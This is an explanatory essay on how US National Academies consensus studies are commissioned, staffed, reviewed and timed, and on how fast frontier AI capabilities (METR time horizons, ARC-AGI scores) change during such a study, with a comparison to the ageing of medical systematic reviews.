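# Slow academy studies and fast-moving frontier AI

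## What national academies are asked to do about AI

A national academy is a learned society, usually with some official recognition, whose members elect new members for distinction in research. Most academies also advise their governments, though their ties to the state differ by country. In France and Spain the academies are close to being an arm of the state. The Royal Society in London, founded in 1660, is a voluntary body that can take public money without losing its independence. Academies in China have considerable power over policy and personnel in their fields. Governments consult academies on subjects as different as soil health and the labour market and, for some years now, on artificial intelligence (AI).

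National academies usually give advice in long reports by expert committees, each typically taking 18 months or more. The most capable AI systems change within months, so a committee can finish careful work on systems that newer ones have already replaced. The fullest record of this difficulty comes from the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine.

### How the US National Academies are set up

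Abraham Lincoln signed the charter of the National Academy of Sciences in March 1863. *An Act to Incorporate the National Academy of Sciences* required the academy to "investigate, examine, experiment, and report upon any subject of science or art" whenever a U.S. government department called on it. The government would cover the actual expenses, but the academy would receive no payment for its services. The act also let the academy write its own rules and fill its own vacancies, so officials do not pick its members. Sister academies for engineering and medicine followed under the same charter in 1964 and 1970. The three private nonprofit institutions together make up the National Academies.

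A government that asks the National Academies for advice deals mostly with their operating arm, the National Research Council. The National Academy of Sciences organised it in 1916, at the president's request, as a measure of national preparedness. Its staff run the studies, and each study has its own committee of unpaid experts. About 6,000 people a year volunteer for the Academies' projects, according to the National Academies' *Principles and Practices That Guide Our Work*, and many of them belong to none of the three academies. The ten-member committee behind the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) included four elected academy members and three people who worked for companies (Microsoft, J.P. Morgan and the payroll firm ADP).

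Governments employ their own scientists, but one official reason to go outside appears in an executive order of 1918, which the U.S. Code reprints with its later amendments. A federal agency may hire the Academy without competitive bidding if it decides that nobody else can supply the necessary "expertise, independence, objectivity, and audience acceptance". Audience acceptance matters because an agency's critics are less likely to believe its own staff than an outside committee, even though both may reach the same conclusion.

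In December 2019, Peter Blair, then an executive director at the National Academies, gave Congress a more detailed comparison of its sources of advice, speaking personally. *Effective Science and Technology Advice for Congress* (Blair, 2019) scored several sources on a scale that ran up to 5. The Academies got 5 for authority and 5 for peer review, but 3 for timeliness. The Congressional Research Service, which answers legislators' questions from inside the Library of Congress, got 2 for authority and 5 for timeliness. These scores are one insider's judgements, but he had no obvious reason to mark the Academies down for speed.

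Until 1995, Congress had an Office of Technology Assessment, whose specialists wrote long studies for its committees. The House committee that handled the office's closure named the National Academy of Sciences among the bodies that could fill in, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*. Blair testified that congressional requests to the Academies doubled, then fell back to the old trend the next year, partly because most academy studies suit executive agencies better than legislators. Congress's own support agencies also shrank. Between 1979 and 2015, the Congressional Research Service lost 28% of its staff and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, lost 44%, according to a 2019 review by the National Academy of Public Administration, which is separate from the National Academy of Sciences despite its name.

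Requests for work on AI come to the Academies from several sources. Congress asked for the future-of-work study in the 2021 defence authorisation act, as an update to a 2017 report on information technology and the workforce, and the National Science Foundation paid for it. The foundation also requested an April 2026 meeting on how to protect AI systems from attack. The National Academies' *Securing AI Systems* describes the intended product as an issue paper on research priorities. A private family fund paid for a June 2026 paper on AI and cybersecurity. The list of past work in the National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence* also includes biosecurity, medical diagnosis, machine learning in safety-critical machines, and the use of AI by state and local governments. Much of that list concerns AI in particular fields, and a smaller part concerns the most advanced systems themselves.

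### Four kinds of document

The Academies publish under several labels that carry different weight. The future-of-work report defines three of them in its front matter.

In a consensus study, a committee of experts reports what it agrees the evidence shows about a written list of questions, called the statement of task. Staff and the sponsor settle these questions before the committee starts. The sponsor is the agency, legislature or foundation that requests the study and usually pays for it. The report typically contains findings, conclusions and recommendations. It passes independent peer review and "represents the position of the National Academies" on the questions in the task.

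A rapid expert consultation is a shorter paper by a few subject experts on a narrow topic that already has a body of evidence. It contains no policy recommendations. The institution reviews it before release, but the views are the authors' own.

Workshop proceedings record what speakers said at an event. The opinions are the individual speakers' own, and the Academies, the planning committee and the other participants do not endorse them.

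The National Academies do not define "position paper" alongside these statements, so the term here means a short statement from an academy, its leaders or a group it convened, without a full study behind it. The three academy presidents issued one in April 2026. *Statement on National Science Board* (McNutt, Liu and Dzau, 2026) restated the institution's commitment to informed decisions about US research. The nearest equivalent on AI is a May 2024 editorial calling for human accountability when scientists use AI in research.

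For a sponsor, the practical difference is that only a consensus study commits the whole institution to telling a government what it should do. *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (Bliss, England and Vigna, 2026) is a rapid expert consultation. The National Academies asked its three authors what steps governments and companies might take, and in the same statement of task ruled out formal findings, recommendations and policy advice. The press release, *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (Galvin, 2026), then opened with the message that the baseline level of cybersecurity across society "must rise". A hurried reader could easily take that for an academy recommendation, but formally it is the opinion of three people, which the institution has reviewed.

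### What counts as frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A general-purpose system, such as a chatbot that also writes software, can do many kinds of task, unlike a program that only reads X-rays. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines frontier AI in almost the same way, as "particularly capable general-purpose AI". *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) likewise uses the term for the subset of general-purpose models at or near the state of the art.

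The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses a broader definition, which includes leading models in specialised domains and the software agents and robots that developers build on them. It sets no fixed threshold for size or computing power, on the grounds that the boundary moves as the technology does. California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025, by contrast, defines a frontier model as a foundation model (a general-purpose model that others can adapt to many uses) trained using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations.

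The choice between these approaches matters more than usual when a study takes 18 months. A numerical threshold in a statute stays the same throughout the study, but the models above it may no longer be the ones people worry about by the end. A definition by capability always covers the current leading models, so a committee that accepts a question about "frontier AI" will end up answering it about different systems. Neither problem is fatal, but whoever drafts the statement of task has to accept one of them.

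### The complaint about slowness

The National Academy of Sciences' *NAS Strategic Plan 2024–2028* reports "a slow decline" in federal requests for traditional consensus studies, which "typically take 18 months or more to complete". Federal leaders told the Academy that they "cannot wait that long". The plan proposes a standing capacity to produce briefer reports in weeks to a few months. The precedent is the COVID-19 pandemic, when the National Research Council answered targeted questions from health authorities within a few weeks or less. The June 2026 cybersecurity paper came out of a rapid response programme of this kind.

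This evidence is fairly weak. The plan gives no figures for the decline and bases its explanation on conversations. An agency may also order fewer studies because its budget is tight or because it cares less about outside advice, and the plan does not separate these causes from impatience. The diagnosis also covers requests on every subject, not just AI, and most of those subjects move more slowly. Still, the institution is admitting a problem with its own main product, and its account fits what others had heard earlier. When the National Academy of Public Administration interviewed members of Congress and their staff for its 2019 review, it found that the deadline for a request was often "a matter of days, not weeks". Its interviewers had trouble getting appointments, so the sample was smaller than they wanted.

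Most of the demand in the same interviews was for speed, but congressional committees also wanted long, peer-reviewed studies before writing a law that could reshape an industry. According to the review, such studies can take years to complete.

People who discuss academy advice often say that a study takes 18 to 24 months. The Academy's own plan supports the lower figure but gives no upper limit. The upper figure has less support. The website PolicyRisk gives 18 to 24 months for a typical study, but the 2019 review uses that range for technology assessments, which the Government Accountability Office writes for Congress. The range is best read as a description of common practice, since no rule fixes the length of a study. The National Academies explain that staff and sponsor agree on each study's questions, duration and cost, and sometimes Congress sets the deadline. One committee's instructions,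 reproduced by the National Academies' *Office of Congressional and Government Affairs (OCGA)*, gave the responsible agency 60 days to arrange a study of soil and human health and set an 18-month deadline for the report.

The wait can also begin well before the study does. A study that Congress mandates typically needs a law first, and Blair said that route takes so long that it rules out many worthwhile projects. The 2021 defence act mandated the future-of-work study, whose committee held its in-person meeting in March 2023 and whose report is dated 2025. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, between the mandate and that meeting.

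A legislature or agency that wants advice on frontier AI has to decide early whether its question can wait, without knowing what the systems will look like when the answer arrives. It may be better off asking a narrower question, or requesting a quicker document that makes no recommendations.

An academy can steer a sponsor towards one format or another, or decline the request. Under their published principles, the National Academies will not take on work for which the evidence base is insufficient, and they want a sponsor or other decision maker who can act on the result. Both conditions are hard to meet for frontier AI, because there may be too little evidence to review if the academy starts early, and the decision may already have been made if it waits. The principles do allow a committee to change a draft report to keep up with a fast-moving technology.

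The Academies do not revise or take down past reports, "even if the context or the science has evolved", apart from rare minor corrections soon after release. They may commission a new study instead. The 2017 report on information technology and the workforce is therefore still available under the Academies' name, alongside its 2025 successor, and readers have to work out which parts of the older report still hold.

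## How a consensus study spends its time, from request to release

A new consensus study goes through about ten steps before its sponsor can read any of the report. The National Academies' *NRC Report Development Procedures*, a set of booklets from about 2005 for committee members and reviewers, gives the fullest public description of these steps. The National Academy of Engineering described the same process in nearly the same words in 2023. Both accounts divide a study into four stages: defining the question, choosing the committee, gathering evidence and drafting, and review. Neither includes the time a sponsor takes to find the money.

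### From request to contract

Some studies start when a sponsor brings the Academies a problem. Others start when one of the Academies' own boards thinks of a topic and looks for a sponsor to fund it. Congress orders only a minority. Blair's testimony, *Science and Technology Advice to Congress* (2006), put these at about 25 of the roughly 200 reports the Academies produced each year.

A congressional order is probably the slowest way to start a study, since it usually requires a law, and Congress decides when to pass it. According to the Stimson Center's *Applying Social and Behavioral Sciences to Human Security Needs* (2023), Congress funds some of the studies it orders and expects the agency to pay for others from its existing funds.

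The Academies' staff and the sponsor exchange drafts of the statement of task until the questions are clear. The executive committee of the National Research Council's governing board must then approve the task, work plan and budget. It often asks for changes and occasionally turns a study down. No source gives a usual duration for this step. The step keeps the sponsor from paying for a question that science cannot answer. It also protects the future committee from the sponsor, who loses control of the study once the task and budget are final.

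The drawback of that protection is that the committee works from questions it did not write. The National Academies' *Consensus Studies* lists a project on "agentic AI" (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) for the Department of War's materials research. The project is still "in formation", but its title already commits the committee to a particular idea of what matters in AI. A committee that finds its task inadequate can petition the executive committee to change it. According to the booklets, such petitions get careful scrutiny because a committee with the right balance for one task may have the wrong balance for another. The National Academies now also require that every sponsor agree to any substantive change.

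The next step is the contract, which the parties negotiate separately for each study. Blair testified that government procurement often takes six to nine months, even after Congress has enacted the mandate. The agency controls the pace, though Congress can at least demand a faster one, as it did with the 60-day limit in the soil-health instructions. This stage protects public money. Blair also saw some good in the arrangement, since agencies that pay study by study tend to ask for things they need, and having many sponsors helps the Academies stay independent of any one of them.

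In the Academies' flow chart, a project "starts when funding is received". Everything described so far happens before that point, so a published study length may not include any of it.

### What Section 15 requires

Federal law begins to affect the schedule when the Academies choose a committee. The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 governs the outside panels that advise federal agencies. The U.S. Congress's amendments to the *Federal Advisory Committee Act* (1997) exempted the National Academy of Sciences' committees from these rules and gave the Academy a shorter list of duties, known as Section 15. The current text is in the U.S. Code's *Requirements relating to National Academy of Sciences*. A federal agency may not use a committee's advice if the Academy neglects one of these duties or if the government actually managed or controlled the committee.

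The Academies have added their own rules, which people easily confuse with the law. Their *Provide Comments on a Project* sets the length of the public comment period, the 2005 booklets set the times for notices and summaries, and their current review guidelines govern outside review.

| Step | Section 15 | The Academies' own rules |
|---|---|---|
| Appointing members | Publish names and short biographies; give the public a reasonable chance to comment; ask members about conflicts of interest; make best efforts to avoid conflicts and achieve balance | 20 calendar days for comment; a detailed definition of a conflict; disclosures going back five years |
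| Evidence meetings | Give public notice, admit the public, and share written material from outsiders, with exceptions | Notice preferably 14 days ahead |
| Closed meetings | Publish a brief summary as soon as practicable | Summary within 10 days |
| Outside review | Name the principal outside reviewers after publication | The review itself, and no release until it ends |
| Final report | Make it public, or an abridged version if it contains protected material | Only minor editorial corrections after sign-off |

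Section 15 doesn't specify a number of days for any of the Academy's duties. It even allows public comment to come just after the appointments if the Academy decides that earlier comment is impracticable. It requires the Academy to name the outside reviewers, but doesn't require outside review. A study could therefore meet every duty in the section and still move very quickly.

The Academy may close an evidence meeting that would disclose the kinds of information the Freedom of Information Act exempts. The booklets give classified and proprietary information as examples. An AI company could therefore, in principle, brief a committee privately about an unreleased system, but readers of the final report would then be less able to check that evidence.

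Section 15 covers advice from a committee working "under an agreement with an agency". Read literally, that wording excludes studies the Academies pay for themselves, such as the greenhouse gas review described in Guillén (2025), *National Academies launches 'fast-track' climate review ahead of EPA rulemaking*. The gap may be small, because by the Academies' definition every consensus study follows their procedures for adhering to Section 15. An older conflict-of-interest policy, the National Academies' *NAS COI Policy*, also treats the duties as binding on the whole institution, including the engineering and medical academies.

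### Choosing the committee

To find committee members, staff ask widely for names, search the literature, and consult academy members, professional associations and other experts. The sponsor may also make suggestions. Staff then recommend a slate, which several levels of the institution review before the president of the National Academy of Sciences approves it provisionally. A typical committee has 10 to 20 members. The staff and the president control how long selection takes, and neither the booklets nor the current rules give a usual length.

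The Academies post the provisional members' names online for a 20-day comment period, which takes up less than 4% of an 18-month study. If they add a member later, the comment period reopens. Members fill in disclosure forms, then discuss their conflicts and biases with each other in a closed session at the first meeting. The committee gets final approval only after that discussion and after staff have looked into any problems, so the first meeting can take place while the membership is still provisional, which saves some time.

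The National Academies' *Policy on Composition and Balance, Conflicts of Interest, and Independence* (2025) normally bars people from serving on a study committee if they currently work for, or take consulting fees from, an organisation whose finances the study could affect "directly and predictably". The same applies to anyone who holds a relevant investment worth $15,000 or more, unless it is in a diversified fund. Investments held by spouses and dependent children also count. People need only disclose past jobs. Strong opinions do not disqualify anyone who remains open to new evidence, though the Academies may add members with contrasting views.

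These rules probably slow a frontier AI study more than most, because many of the people who know the newest systems best work for the companies that build them or own shares in those companies. How serious the conflict is depends on the study's question. The future-of-work committee had a member from Microsoft, but a study on whether to license frontier models would affect such a company's finances much more directly. The Academies can appoint someone with a conflict only when they cannot find an available person with the same expertise and no conflict. Staff have to search first, and if they find no one, they have to publish the conflict when the committee forms and again in the report.

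Without these checks, a company or campaign group that disliked the result could attack the committee's membership and ignore its argument.

### Evidence, drafting and agreement

The National Academies have no laboratories, so a committee reads published research, takes submissions, and hears invited witnesses at meetings that are mostly open to the public. Between meetings, members and staff gather information on their own. The members have other jobs, so the schedule depends heavily on when they are all free. Blair cited the difficulty of arranging meetings among busy volunteers as one reason a study takes so long.

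How long a study takes also depends heavily on how much evidence it sets out to collect. Susan Hassmiller worked on the National Academy of Medicine's second report on the future of nursing while also advising its sponsor, the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation. In Campaign for Action's *The National Academy of Medicine is About to Release a New Future* (2021), she wrote that consensus studies "generally take a few years". The nursing committee held public sessions in Chicago, Philadelphia and Seattle, and the foundation paid for outside research and for listening sessions with nurses around the country. When COVID-19 arrived, the study added a session on it, which shows that a committee can respond to a major event partway through, though doing so adds work.

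The committee drafts its report in private, which keeps sponsors and lobbyists out of the discussion while members are still changing their minds. Individual members usually write sections, the chair guides the work, and staff join the pieces together. But the whole committee is the author and every member has to sign off, so the slowest or least persuaded member in effect determines how long drafting takes.

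Committees aim for unanimity and most reach it, but the rules do not require it. A member who still disagrees at the end can write a dissent of up to 5,000 words, which goes into the report as an appendix. According to the booklets, committees should not substantially weaken their conclusions to reach agreement, and explaining a disagreement may be more valuable than a bland joint statement. A committee that reports its disagreements can finish sooner, but it may disappoint a sponsor who wanted one clear answer.

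According to the booklets, a committee studying risk with incomplete data should separate the conclusions that rest on evidence from those that rest on informed judgement, and should state and justify its assumptions. This advice would apply to most questions about the dangers of frontier AI. Following it slows drafting but helps later readers see which conclusions depend on how a particular system behaved.

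### Outside review and release

The draft goes to outside reviewers once every committee member is satisfied with it. The Report Review Committee, made up of members of the three academies, oversees the process. The reviewers see the whole draft and the statement of task, and the authors receive their comments without names. Reviewers judge whether the evidence supports the conclusions and whether the report answers its questions, but they do not have to agree with the findings. Hassmiller wrote that up to a few dozen experts take part.

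The committee answers the comments in writing, though it need not accept them. One or two outside experts, called monitors, then decide whether the response is good enough, and they can ask for another round. After they recommend approval, the Academies' Office of Peer Review makes the final decision. The institution can also require additional internal checks for some content, including original data analysis, modelling, classified information, and recommendations about an agency's structure, budget or legal powers. A sponsor who asks for advice on creating a new AI regulator should therefore expect a slower review than one who asks what the research shows.

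The reviewers, authors and monitors together determine how long review takes, and again the rules give no usual duration. According to the booklets, the most common fault in draft reports is inadequate support for conclusions and recommendations. Authors who have argued over a text for a year may well stop noticing such gaps.

After sign-off, staff edit the report and plan its release. They may brief the sponsor and members of Congress up to 24 hours before publication, but by then the text is final and the sponsor cannot suggest changes. Before that, the sponsor receives no findings. The booklets explain that an early briefing can lock a committee into a position that the evidence does not fully support, and that it lets critics claim the sponsor approved the conclusions. Both reasons are sound, but the rule leaves an official who must make a decision in month 12 without any findings from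 the study. Blair told a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in 2019 that the Academies were considering ways to provide information while a study was under way.

### Three clocks

Published figures for the length of a study differ. The 2005 booklets give six months to two years. In 2006, Blair gave an average of 18 months and added that a study can take longer. In 2012, the National Academies told potential sponsors to expect six to 18 months. Hassmiller put it at a few years in 2021, and the National Academy of Sciences' current strategic plan gives 18 months or more.

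Eighteen months was the top of the 2012 range and is the bottom of the current one, but the figures are too loose to show that studies have become slower. None of them comes with start and end dates for a set of studies, so they are statements about what is typical, not measurements. Most also have no stated starting point for the count. Shorter studies may also have moved to newer formats, leaving the longer ones as consensus studies.

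People commonly measure a study's length from one of three starting points to its release. The request clock starts when someone asks for the study, the meeting clock starts when the committee first meets, and the evidence clock starts at the evidence cut-off, the date after which the committee adds little or no new evidence.

In an invented example, a study is released four years after it is requested. Suppose Congress takes 15 months to turn the request into law, and the agency takes nine more to sign a contract, the top of Blair's range. The Academies then take six months to assemble a committee, the committee works for a year before sending out its draft, and review and release take another six months. Only the nine-month figure comes from a source. The other intervals are assumptions, though the last two add up to the familiar 18 months.

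| Event | Month | Months left until release |
|---|---|---|
| First request | 0 | 48 |
| Law passes | 15 | 33 |
| Money arrives | 24 | 24 |
| Committee first meets | 30 | 18 |
| Draft goes to reviewers | 42 | 6 |
| Release | 48 | 0 |

The length of this study depends on when the count starts. The legislator who asked for it could say it took four years, the Academies would say two, counting from when the money arrived, and the committee's chair could say 18 months. Real studies show the same spread. The future-of-work report came out roughly four years after its mandate but only about two years after its committee's in-person meeting.

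For frontier AI, the request clock shows whether the question is still likely to matter when the answer comes. The evidence clock shows the age of the report's newest facts, but most of the evidence is older. In the example, a witness who testified in month 31 described AI systems as they were 17 months before release, even though the evidence cut-off was only six months before release.

The practical cut-off for new material is usually the day the draft goes to reviewers, because they can only judge what is in it. The committee can still change the text until sign-off at the end of review. To add a new AI system during review, it must get all its members to approve the revised draft and must also satisfy the monitors.

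Neither Section 15 nor the published review criteria require a report to state its cut-off date. A sponsor can easily ask for the date in the statement of task, which would save later readers from having to guess it.

### Whether money, staff or law would help

The remedy for a slow stage depends on who is holding it up. The remedies in the last column below are judgements based on how each stage works, since nobody has tested them against each other.

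| Stage | Who controls the clock | Published duration | What would shorten it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing a mandate | Congress | None | Law, or a sponsor who needs no mandate |
| Statement of task | Staff, sponsor, governing board | None | Staff |
| Contract | Sponsoring agency | Often 6–9 months | Law, or money from elsewhere |
| Nominations and conflict checks | Staff, Academy president | None | Staff |
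| Public comment | The Academies | 20 days | Their own rules |
| Evidence meetings | Volunteers' calendars | None | Money and staff |
| Drafting to agreement | The committee | None | Staff, and a narrower task |
| Review and response | Reviewers, authors, monitors | None | Staff and their own rules |
| Editing and briefings | The Academies | Briefings up to 24 hours before release | Staff |

Law dominates the early rows and almost vanishes after the contract. Congress could repeal Section 15 tomorrow and save very little time.

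Contract negotiation is the easiest delay to shorten, because taking longer over it does not improve the science. An agency ought to want a study before it spends public money on one, but it can make that decision once for a series of questions and sign a standing agreement. The Government Accountability Office has had a contract with the Academies since 2001 for help in finding experts, so such arrangements are possible at least for smaller services. Private money avoids the delay altogether. Blair's two examples of studies finished in about six months, *Rising Above the Gathering Storm* and *Making the Nation Safer*, were also his examples of studies that the Academies funded from their endowment or from foundations. That does not prove that the funding made them fast, since both also had urgent subjects.

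Cutting the conflict-of-interest checks on committee members would be a mistake for frontier AI, where the companies have so much money at stake and the public has good reason to be suspicious. Doing the checks earlier would save time. Staff could keep a list of willing experts with up-to-date disclosures and draw up a slate while the contract is still being negotiated, though they would spend some time on studies that never happen. Shortening the public comment period would save at most 20 days, and the law already allows comment after members are appointed.

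The time spent on meetings and drafting has some value, because people from different fields need a while to understand each other and open hearings let outsiders object before the conclusions are settled. But much of it probably goes to waiting for the next date when members are free. More staff could prepare evidence and draft text between meetings, and shorter, more frequent meetings might suit a fast-moving subject better. Paying members might get more of their attention, but it would make the arrangement somewhat easier for critics to attack. A narrower task is the cheapest remedy, and the sponsor has to choose it at the start.

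Dropping independent review would save the most time late in a study, when the evidence is already ageing, but it would also remove the check that catches unsupported conclusions. The Academies describe this review as the hallmark that sets them apart. Recruiting reviewers before the draft is ready and giving them firm deadlines would save time without changing the standard. For frontier AI, the Academies could also ask at least one reviewer to mark every claim that newer systems have made doubtful. This wouldn't shorten the review, but it would give the committee a last chance to move its evidence cut-off to a later date.

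The Academies have tried to speed up staff work. National Academies (2025) announced a restructuring that moves most of the work of five programme divisions into two centres. Its aims included timeliness and financial sustainability as federal budgets change. The announcement set no target for how long a study should take. Because so many stages have to wait for staff, studies could easily become slower if the reorganisation left fewer people to run each one.

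## How much frontier AI changes during one study

A sponsor can estimate how stale a report will be from how long after the evidence was gathered it will be read and how fast the subject changes. If a measure of AI capability doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2<sup>*T*/*d*</sup> over *T* months, because *T*/*d* is the number of doublings in that time.

With a doubling time of seven months, the measure grows about 6 times during an 18-month study and about 11 times during a 24-month one. With a doubling time of four months, it grows about 23 times in 18 months and 64 times in 24. The measure therefore grows more during an 18-month study at the faster pace than during a 24-month study at the slower one, so a sponsor should worry about the doubling time at least as much as about the schedule.

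The result is much smaller if T runs only from the evidence cut-off. At a four-month doubling time, six months of review and editing allow growth by a factor of about 2.8. But people keep using a report after its release, and three years after the cut-off the formula gives a factor of 512. Nobody should take that figure literally, but it suggests that most of the ageing happens after publication.

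### What METR's doubling time measures

The best-known doubling time for AI comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR pays software engineers and other specialists to do a set of tasks and records how long each task takes them. It then has an AI agent (a model with software that lets it act on a computer) attempt each task, usually six times, and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The agent's time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the predicted chance is 50%.

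METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* lists several misreadings of this number. A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works, and agents typically finish several times faster. It also doesn't mean that the agent can do anything a person can do in two hours, because the tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can score them. The human testers are new to each task, so they resemble new hires more than experienced employees. The 50% success rate is an average over very uneven results. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, but on tasks of roughly that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

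METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), published in January, gives three doubling times, depending on where the trend starts. This is what the formula makes of them:

| Start of trend | Doubling time | Growth in 18 months | Growth in 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 7 times | 13 times |
| 2023 | 131 days | 18 times | 48 times |
| 2024 | 89 days | 73 times | about 300 times |

The first row is slightly higher than the earlier example because METR rounds 196 days, about six and a half months, up to seven. The middle row is probably the best for planning because it leaves out the slower years before 2023 but still covers more than two years of models. It is also close to the four-month figure in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The row's uncertainty range, 107 to 161 days, implies growth of 11 to 35 times in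 18 months.

Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, has a time horizon of 320 minutes in the January figures. Eighteen months of growth at the three rates would raise that to about one working week, two and a half weeks, or ten weeks. A committee advising on how closely people should supervise AI agents might well give different advice in each case.

### How far to trust the estimate

The estimated doubling time is fairly robust. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less stable. Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28–47%, and a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may also have given its harder tasks to its stronger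 testers, an untested bias that could change the doubling time.

A time horizon 18 times as long does not mean that a model is 18 times as capable. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people two to 30 minutes were about equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues more broadly that AI capability has no scale like degrees Celsius, on which every unit is the same size. The formula calculates how much a particular measure has changed, and a committee still has to decide whether to change its advice as a result.

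Even people who know the measure well have trouble forecasting with it. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the longest horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours. By early March, METR had estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, with a range from 5.3 to 66, and Cotra (2026) had called the January forecasts for software engineering "much too conservative" in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

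Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. METR released its enlarged set of tasks at the end of January 2026, and by 8 May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The set contained only 31 tasks that would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for five of them. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's next round of evidence in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and they too found that measurement was becoming more difficult. A committee that chose a benchmark at its first meeting could easily find by its last meeting that the benchmark no longer separated the leading models.

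The formula also assumes a constant doubling time, but the doubling time may change during the study. METR investigated how much AI was speeding up AI research at Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises the result as progress at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. If the pace doubled halfway through an 18-month study, a four-month doubling time would become two months, and total growth would be about 108 times instead of 23. This calculation is only an illustration, since the Anthropic estimate used a different index of capability. The estimate is also hard for outsiders to check. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and much of that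 evidence had several plausible interpretations.

### Scores that jump

Test scores show the same speed more concretely, though they don't follow a smooth curve. ARC Prize, a foundation, runs a series of reasoning tests for AI. ARC-AGI-2 consists of puzzles whose rules the solver must work out from a few examples. ARC-AGI-3 puts an agent into unfamiliar games without instructions, where it must discover the rules and the goal.

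| Test | Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 (OpenAI) | 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 37.6% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 0.50% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0.43% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 62.7% |
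| ARC-AGI-3 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 70.3% |

*ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet and colleagues, 2025) reports the 3% figure, and the December 2025 score comes from ARC Prize. Mowshowitz quotes ARC Prize's November 2026 figures in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). In 18 months, the usual minimum length of a consensus study, OpenAI's models went from failing nearly all of ARC-AGI-2 to solving nearly all of it.

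ARC-AGI-3 is the more awkward case for a committee. Buntz (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* that every leading system scored below 1% when the test came out in March 2026. Five weeks later, scores had not improved, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. Anyone extrapolating from those two dates would have predicted no progress. By September the best score was above 60%, so a committee that closed its evidence in May and released its report in November would have wrongly described the test as nearly impossible for AI.

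The September score also depended heavily on the test setup. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with the standard software, which lets a model keep notes as it plays. The same model scored 99.9% with an adapter that preserved its hidden reasoning between steps. ARC Prize published both numbers on launch day, as The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out. If a report quotes a score without the date, model and setup, later readers can't tell real progress from a change of software.

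These tests probably exaggerate the general pace. Their designers choose tasks that current models cannot do, so scores start near zero and have a lot of room to rise, and companies have a strong incentive to improve on well-known tests. Other measures have moved more steadily. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress sped up on several measures around the time companies began training models to reason at length. It found no speed-up on a set of machine-learning problems that allowed five attempts and no outside tools, a kind of work that companies had not targeted in their recent training.

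### How medicine measures the ageing of reviews

Medical researchers have studied this problem for longer, because doctors rely on systematic reviews, which combine all the trials on a question. In *How Quickly Do Systematic Reviews Go Out of Date?*, Shojania and colleagues (2007) measured how long 100 reviews lasted before new evidence appeared that would have mattered to a reader, such as a result that gained or lost statistical significance or an effect that changed in size by at least half. The median review lasted 5.5 years. But 7% showed signs of being out of date on the day they were published, and 11% did so within two years of their last literature search, according to *Assessment of publication time in Campbell systematic reviews*.

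Reviews go out of date faster in fields where researchers publish more. *Systematic online living evidence summaries* cites a median of just under three years before reviews in such fields are out of date. It also describes a review of animal studies of nerve pain in which a second search, three years after the first, found 11,000 new publications to screen.

But new publications don't always change the answer. *Time-to-update of systematic reviews relative to the availability of new evidence* followed reviews published in 2010 by Cochrane, an international network of medical reviewers. Of 204 updated reviews that pooled trial results on their main outcome, only eight changed their conclusion. The number is low partly because new trials arrive slowly, and more than half of the 204 had none to add to that analysis. *Time to Update and Quantitative Changes in the Results* cites earlier research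 on Cochrane updates, which also found that only 3–9% changed results or conclusions.

The method carries over to frontier AI quite well. An academy could decide in advance what would indicate that a finding had expired, then go back to its old AI reports and measure how long each finding lasted. Medical researchers are also better at dating their evidence. *Are systematic reviews up-to-date at the time of publication?* examined 300 reviews and found that 90% gave the date of their last search in the full text. The median time from that search to publication was eight months. An academy that took six months for review and release would therefore be no slower at this stage than the median medical review, even though frontier AI changes much faster than medicine.

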